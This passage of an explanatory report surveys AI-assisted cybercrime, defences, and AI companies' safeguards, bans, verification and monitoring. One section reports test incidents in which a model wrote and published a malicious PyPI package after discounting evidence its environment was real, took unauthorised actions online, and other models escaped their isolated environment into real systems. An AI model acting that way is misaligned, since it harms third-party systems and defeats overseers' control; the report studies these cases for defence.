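Unit 42 concludes that existing defences are good enough because its products detected all 12 samples. That result is compatible with a true detection rate as low as about 78%, and the evidence is weaker still because seven of the samples are so similar. The study also searched for exact copies of known files, so it would have missed a script written for a single victim, like the one Huntress found. Although Unit 42 published the survey in August 2026, its data from customers' computers end in June 2025, before most of the cases described here. The survey is good evidence that public collections exaggerated the threat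 in early 2025, but it provides little evidence about the threat in late 2026.

Sophos also found false leads when it reviewed 86 cases from July 2025 to June 2026 that its staff had tagged as involving AI. It confirmed that attackers had used AI in 34 of them. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, published in May 2026, gives a more alarming account, describing a move from early experiments to use on an industrial scale. The two findings are compatible because attackers can routinely use AI to write code and plan attacks without leaving anything in the malware that an investigator would recognise.

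Talos found records of attackers' sessions with Claude Code, Gemini and similar tools, which the attackers had accidentally exposed. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!*, reports that they used AI to write malicious software, run larger criminal campaigns and look for security flaws. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) adds that they relied mostly on closed models, and that one built a chatbot to cheat cryptocurrency users. These records show directly how attackers used AI, which researchers otherwise mostly have to infer from the finished code. However, the records come only from attackers who left them exposed, so the most disciplined groups are probably missing.

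### More attackers, faster attackers or new abilities?

Researchers agree that AI helps attackers somewhat but disagree about how. It could let more people write malware, let the same people work faster, or enable attacks that were previously impossible.

The Huntress script supports the first view, because someone who overlooked the example name in it probably couldn't have written it alone. Anthropic goes further, saying that attackers no longer need to be sophisticated to carry out sophisticated attacks. Among the 832 accounts, technical skill correlated at only 0.28 with the rest of the risk score and accounted for about 8% of its variation.

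Biasini reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In the exposed records, how much AI helped depended largely on the attacker's skill. Beginners produced malware that worked but could do little, and they struggled to improve it. Experts built complex and impressive tools. The conclusions differ partly because Anthropic's score measures how concerning a request is, while Biasini judged what people produced. A beginner can make a very worrying request and still fail to use the answer. AI has probably increased the number of people who can produce some malware much more than the number who can run a serious campaign.

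There is better evidence that AI saves attackers time. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, the data-theft group whose stolen AI keys came up earlier, took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work. In another break-in, they went from one stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Unit 42 also cites FunkSec, whose makers produced seven versions in six days, but this is weak evidence because a programmer can easily build a slightly changed version every day without AI.

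In May 2026, Google reported that a criminal group had a "zero-day" exploit, which Google believed the group had developed with AI. A zero-day exploit is code that takes advantage of a security flaw for which no fix exists yet. This one bypassed the second login step in a popular tool for administering computers. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), the group planned to use it against many victims, but its own mistakes probably interfered. AI may have given this group a new ability, though skilled people were finding zero-day flaws long before AI.

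Fetterman instead sees the novelty in what he calls effort displacement. An attacker who uses AI to work faster still has to be present, but if an agent takes over a whole phase of the attack, that phase continues while the attacker sleeps. One person can then run more attacks than he could follow.

Recorded Future's *AI Malware* is more sceptical, arguing that AI speeds up familiar work and that most attempts to let AI direct attacks still rely heavily on people. That is a fair description of the Huntress case but a poor one of GTG-20006 and the ShinyHunters affiliates. Andy Piazza, who leads threat intelligence at Unit 42, thinks AI-assisted attacks don't yet require companies to redesign their defences, though he sees early signs of change.

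None of these reports compares attackers who had AI with similar attackers who didn't, which would be necessary to properly measure how much AI helped. Most of the companies involved sell AI or protection against it. The attackers were also not using the most capable models. Anthropic found no use of its Fable or Mythos models in the cyber operations it described in September. Guru and colleagues say Mythos Preview can find and exploit flaws almost as well as the most skilled human researchers.

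### A malicious package that no user asked for

AI can also write and release malware when nobody intends harm. During a cybersecurity test that Anthropic ran with the security company Irregular, Claude Mythos 5 wrote a malicious software package and published it on PyPI, the main public site from which programmers install Python code. According to AI Incident Database's *Claude Mythos 5*, the model was pursuing a fictional target. The package was public for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including some at a security company.

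The testers had told the model it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the test environment connected. The model also ran without its usual safeguards against cyberattacks, as is normal in tests of this kind. Anthropic still judged the behaviour misaligned, because the model had discounted evidence that its surroundings were real. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, is to investigate, with access to the records and to Anthropic's staff.

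The configuration was not solely to blame. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions an incident at the UK's AI Security Institute in which testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and it took unauthorised actions online. Biasini describes a test in which OpenAI's models escaped their isolated environment and broke into the working systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

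These cases don't fit a definition of misuse that requires a malicious user. A risk score that multiplied intent by harm would give the PyPI package zero, because it came from a test, with no malicious intent. But the package ran on 15 real systems, as many as a lot of criminal malware ever reaches, and its origin made no difference to the owners of those systems.

### Detecting behaviour instead of known files

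The oldest way to detect malware is by signature, a pattern that identifies a known file. The simplest signature is a hash, a short string calculated from the file's contents. Changing a single character in the file produces a different hash, so a rewritten program no longer matches. A signature can also be a distinctive piece of the program's code, which takes more work to disguise.

A simple calculation shows what faster rewriting does to this defence. Suppose defenders need D hours to recognise each new version and block it everywhere, and the attacker then needs R hours to produce the next one. The share of the time during which the malware works is

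D / (D + R)

If D is 24 hours and a programmer needs two weeks (336 hours) to write a new version, the malware works about 7% of the time. If an agent needs one hour, it works 96% of the time. These invented numbers illustrate why GTG-20006's automated rebuilding matters even if each new version is no better than the last. Defenders can also use AI to reduce D, for example by having a model write detection rules from a record of what the malware did. To return to 7% against an agent that needs one hour, they would have to reduce D to about four minutes.

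Behavioural detection monitors what a program does. However it is written, a stealer has to open the browser's password store and send the passwords somewhere. Security software can therefore stop an unfamiliar program that does both within a minute of starting. Huntress recovered the clumsy script from the Windows activity log, and argues that AI can easily change the code but not the steps needed to map a network.

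Rewriting weakens this method less, but it still helps the attacker. An attacker who buys the victim's security product can test each new version against it, as in the laboratory that Sophos found, and look for behaviour that raises no alarm. This testing is risky for the attacker, because many products send suspicious files to their maker for analysis. Harmless programs can also behave like malware. A backup tool reads thousands of files and sends them to another computer, so a company that blocks everything suspicious will also block some of its own work. Malware that chooses its actions while it runs, as CLOSEDQUORUM is designed to, could act in a less predictable order, though each action would still be visible.

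### Limiting which programs may run

A company can also let its computers run only programs on an approved list. Rewriting malware doesn't defeat this, since the new file isn't on the list either. Signature detection, by contrast, allows any file that nobody has recognised as harmful.

The list of approved programs has to be strict. One that accepted any signed program would have allowed the false recipe app, which carried a valid digital signature from a company. That signature has since been revoked. Attackers can also misuse approved programs. The Huntress attacker's script ran in a command tool that comes with Windows and that administrators need. A company can apply least privilege here too, by restricting the tool to the few employees who use it.

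Lists of approved software work worst for programmers, who create and install new code every day. Programmers can at least delay installing new packages. A company that waited a day before installing anything newly published on PyPI would not have run the Mythos 5 package, which was gone within about an hour.

### Patching

Patching a flaw stops every version of an exploit that depends on it. When Google found the criminals' zero-day exploit, it alerted the maker of the administration tool, which issued a patch. Google thinks this may have prevented the planned attack.

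But a patch protects only the computers that install it, and publishing it can show attackers where the flaw was. Anthropic describes criminals who race to exploit flaws after the patch is out. Suppose a company installs patches once every 30 days, and new patches come out at random times in between. If attackers need 20 days to write an exploit, the company is exposed for an average of 1.7 days per flaw. If AI cuts that to one day, the average exposure rises to 14 days. Installing patches every day would reduce it to zero. Guru and colleagues urge companies to patch faster, though a hospital or factory may have to test a patch first, because a faulty one can stop its equipment.

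Patching also does not stop attackers who use stolen passwords. The attacker in the Huntress case logged in with valid credentials, which a fully patched server would also have accepted.

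## Can AI companies stop their models from being misused this way?

AI companies can stop many criminal requests and close the accounts behind them, but they can't take back what a model has already written or monitor models that run on other people's computers. They may notice an attack before its victims do, while someone is still preparing it. Their main difficulty is that honest people ask for much of the same code as criminals do.

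### Six layers of control

Suppose a customer asks a model to build a login page that looks like a particular bank's. The request could meet these controls:

1. The model decides whether to refuse. It sees the request and the rest of its context, so it will probably refuse a customer who mentions stealing passwords. If the customer claims to work for the bank, the model can't check.
2. A misuse classifier reads the request, the answer or both. The customer isn't talking to the classifier, so a story that convinced the main model may not convince it. The company can also update it without retraining the main model.
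3. Software and investigators review the whole account. One login page is unremarkable, but requests for pages imitating twelve banks in a week are not. The review can also show that several accounts belong to one group.
4. The company bans the account. This reveals nothing new, but it stops every later request from that account, including those that would have looked harmless.
5. The company exchanges warnings with other companies and the authorities. The bank knows whether it ordered the page, and a web host can see whether people are visiting it.
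6. A customer who does security work for a living applies for verified access. The company then knows who is asking and for whom they work, which the text of a request can't prove.

According to Guru and colleagues, Anthropic's most capable models now block individual requests for prohibited work, such as developing ransomware. When they reviewed accounts, they found that the number of attack methods an account used was a poor measure of how dangerous it was. GTG-1002, the group whose agent carried out much of an espionage campaign in 2025, used 30 methods from the MITRE catalogue, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. It stood out because its agent linked those methods into a complete attack, which no single request would have shown.

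Account review can also uncover large networks. Anthropic traced 16 accounts to two linked Iranian surveillance units, and about 70 fake news sites to one account run by a French advertising agency. But it found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic only after a tip from outside investigators. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes groups that use several companies' models, so each company may see only a harmless-looking part of the work.

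### The same code for honest and criminal purposes

Security tools are often dual-use, meaning that they have both legitimate and criminal uses:

| Request | Legitimate use | Criminal use | What makes the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of a company's login page | A phishing exercise for its staff | Stealing passwords | Whether the company agreed |
| A test that breaks into a server through a known flaw | Checking that a patch works | Stealing data | Whether the server's owner agreed |
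| A program that controls a distant computer | Technical support | Spying on the user | Whether the computer's owner agreed |

The same code can be used legitimately or misused, depending on whether there is consent, and a request contains at most a claim of consent. In one case in its September 2026 report, Anthropic found that Claude refused nine of ten openly malicious requests but was less consistent when the purpose was not visible.

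The same person can do both legitimate security work and malicious hacking. Anthropic identified two members of a Chinese-speaking espionage group as computing undergraduates. One had been an intern at a security company and was applying for a job at another. A suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters claimed to have earned rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies that he had also broken into and extorted.

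### What a wrong refusal costs

If a model helps a criminal, the victims may lose money or data. If it wrongly refuses a hospital technician who wants to test a patch for a security flaw, the hospital may stay exposed for longer. The technician may also switch to a model with weaker safeguards.

A simple calculation shows how these costs compare. Let p be the chance that the person asking is malicious, H the extra harm a malicious person could do with the answer, and B the benefit of the answer to an honest person. Refusing is the better choice when

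p × H > (1 − p) × B, or p > B / (B + H)

If the harm would be 99 times the benefit, the model should refuse whenever the chance of malice is above 1%. If the harm would be only four times the benefit, the threshold rises to 20%. The harm includes only what the answer makes possible, so it is small for a tool that anyone can already download. Nobody knows the true values for most requests, so companies have to estimate them.

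Companies publish few error rates for their safeguards against cybercrime, and Guru and colleagues give none for Anthropic's. The best-documented figures are for other dangers and an old model. In early 2025, Anthropic tested classifiers meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The classifiers reduced the success rate of 10,000 machine-written attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals in a sample of ordinary customers' traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 3,800 per million requests, though the increase could be due to chance.

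Classifiers for malware would probably block more harmless requests and miss more harmful ones than classifiers for nerve agents. Few honest customers need detailed help with nerve agents, but programmers and administrators write code every day that an attacker could also use.

### Verified access for defenders

Verification makes it safer to answer a dual-use request because it lowers p, the probability that the requester is malicious. Suppose 5% of the people who ask for a certain test are malicious, and the model should refuse when p is above 1%, so without verification it has to refuse everyone. If only 0.5% of verified customers are malicious, the model can help verified customers and continue to refuse everyone else.

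Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets defenders get help with the riskier dual-use tasks. OpenAI's *Security* page lists posts from August and September 2026 on expanding its Daybreak programme and putting its strongest cyber models "in more trusted hands".

A verified account is also more valuable to a thief. Anthropic reports that some groups try to reach restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted-access programmes. GTG-50020, the Russian-speaking group that stole keys from an AI company, attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. It tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but none worked.

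Verification can also exclude legitimate users. A self-taught researcher with no employer might fail a background check that the student with the internship might have passed. A company can reduce this problem by accepting other evidence, such as a record of responsibly reported flaws, but the affiliate who collected rewards from his own victims might have had such a record too.

### What a ban leaves behind

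Banning an account doesn't affect software the customer has already built. A consultant in Mali used Claude to develop a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. Anthropic banned the account, which disrupted further design work. But the platform runs on local computers with local models, and Anthropic acknowledges that the ban did not stop it.

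Banned customers can also come back. OpenAI's 2025 report describes an influence operation, probably Russian, that returned to ChatGPT after a ban. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reports that when OpenAI closed the accounts of a scam network in Cambodia, it also blocked new registrations. That makes returning harder, but a determined group can open many accounts. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* reports Anthropic's claim that operators affiliated with Alibaba used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers as training material for Alibaba's models. At the peak, they exchanged nearly 3 million messages a day with Claude.

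Other criminals use stolen accounts and keys. The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* reports that, according to Google, their prices on criminal markets more than doubled in 2026. Bans may have raised prices by making access scarcer, but demand has also grown, and we can't tell from the price alone how much each contributed.

### Models that nobody can monitor

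With an open-weight model, the company has no account to review or close, and users can undo any training that makes the model refuse.

Some of the people in Anthropic's September report already ran models on their own computers. The Malian platform uses local models, and a developer in China who used Claude to build software for suppressing air defences also connected that software to a model on an internal network. Anthropic banned both customers, but it can't see what anyone asks those local models.

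The best closed models are still more capable than open-weight ones, and the largest open-weight models need expensive hardware that some criminals lack. But open-weight models keep improving, so refusals by closed models mostly delay attackers. The delay is useful if defenders find and patch flaws first. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic studies what its most capable model could do in an attack before the public can use it.

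Safeguards on closed models still matter because many attackers choose those models. Session records that attackers accidentally exposed show that they relied mostly on closed models, despite the risk of a ban.

There is a strong case for releasing open-weight models. A hospital can run one on its own computers, so patients' notes never reach an AI company. Researchers can examine the weights, and much of what is known about memorisation comes from open models. Defenders can test their own systems without applying for permission, and they can't lose the model through a mistaken ban or a price rise.

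The main argument against releasing a model is that the developer can't take it back if it turns out to be dangerous. The benefits therefore outweigh the risks most clearly when the model adds little to what criminals can already do. Developers should measure how much it adds before release, because they have almost no control afterwards.

### Two recent threat reports

The latest threat reports from OpenAI and Google describe very different kinds of misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, covers a Russian and an Iranian influence campaign. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the Russians ran a fake research organisation in Latin America. Its local employees apparently didn't know who was behind it and seem to have produced much of its published research themselves.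 ChatGPT was only one of the campaign's tools, so closing the accounts alone would not have shut down the organisation.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's report of 16 November is about agents used in cyberattacks and covers other companies' models as well as Gemini. According to *Google*, Mancini's (2026) article for The Hill, the company warned that attackers now use agents to study software updates, work out which flaw each one fixes and build an attack that exploits that flaw. Google announced that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived", but put the threat at "Stage 5", which still involves at least one human operator. Its chief analyst, John Hultquist, said that the attacks exploit unfixed flaws faster and on a larger scale, rather than relying on groundbreaking methods.

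The companies' different sources probably explain part of the contrast. OpenAI sees most clearly what people do with its own models. CyberInsider noted that Google's previous report, from September, also drew on break-ins investigated by its security company Mandiant. Google can therefore describe attacks that never involved Gemini. OpenAI's 2025 report also includes accounts whose users wanted help with phishing, so criminals' use of ChatGPT is not limited to propaganda.

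Google also has a product to sell. *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) presents the findings together with Google AI Threat Defense. The findings may still be accurate, but Hultquist describes the attacks better than the slogan does.

### Monitoring and customers' privacy

To review an account, a company has to examine the customer's conversations. Anthropic's September report shows how revealing these can be. It mentions one operator's job interviews, and another's analysis of messages exported from a private Telegram group with 244 members, most of whom had probably never dealt with Anthropic. Anthropic also says two Chinese AI companies, Moonshot and DeepSeek, secretly forwarded their customers' requests to Claude. One of those requests included surveillance footage of a person someone was tracking.

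Most customers are innocent, and even a cautious monitoring system will expose some of their conversations to human reviewers. If a company handles 100 million conversations a day and its software flags 0.1% of them, people would have 100,000 conversations a day to read. A lawyer or a dissident who knows this may reasonably avoid the service. The stored conversations could also leak, or a government could demand them.

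Companies can make monitoring less intrusive by having software do the first check, letting employees read only flagged conversations, and deleting the rest quickly. But account review needs weeks of history to find a pattern, so quick deletion makes it less effective. Monitoring is easiest to justify when it is limited to a short list of serious crimes and the company records which employee read what. Customers should also know when a company will report them. Anthropic says it shares intelligence with authorities "where appropriate", which gives customers little idea of when that would happen.

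### What outsiders can check

Companies decide which cases to publish, and outsiders can check only some of the claims:

| Claim | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|
| A fake website or organisation existed | Yes, and they can contact the people named on it |
| An attack came from certain servers | Partly, by comparing published addresses with their own records |
| The model refuses a certain kind of request | Yes, if the company lets them test it |
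| The accounts belonged to a particular government | Seldom, because the evidence is mostly in private account data |
| The company caught most of the misuse | No, because nobody outside knows the total |

Journalists have confirmed parts of some reports. In August 2026, OpenAI accused the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community", of publishing copied and misattributed academic work (*Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*, 2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that researchers said the institute had falsely claimed them as affiliates (*OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, 2026). This supports OpenAI's description of the institute, but not its claim that the people using the banned ChatGPT accounts were in Russia.

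The reports also leave out numbers that would show how well the safeguards work, such as the usual time from first misuse to ban, the share of cases that outsiders discovered and the number of bans reversed on appeal. Readers would learn more from these figures than from another list of striking examples, and Anthropic says that its own cases "aren't typical misuse". A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *LLM-Based Social Engineering Scams* (2026) asked how long the Cambodian scam network had used ChatGPT before OpenAI stopped it, and why WhatsApp had to alert OpenAI. Both are good questions to ask about every case.

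A company's admissions are more believable than its assurances, because it has little reason to invent failures. Anthropic admits that its safeguards "did not perform uniformly" in three linked Chinese surveillance cases. It also says it found no use of its Fable or Mythos models in the cyber operations, but that is weaker evidence because it depends on Anthropic's ability to detect misuse. An independent auditor with access to the account records could test that statement.
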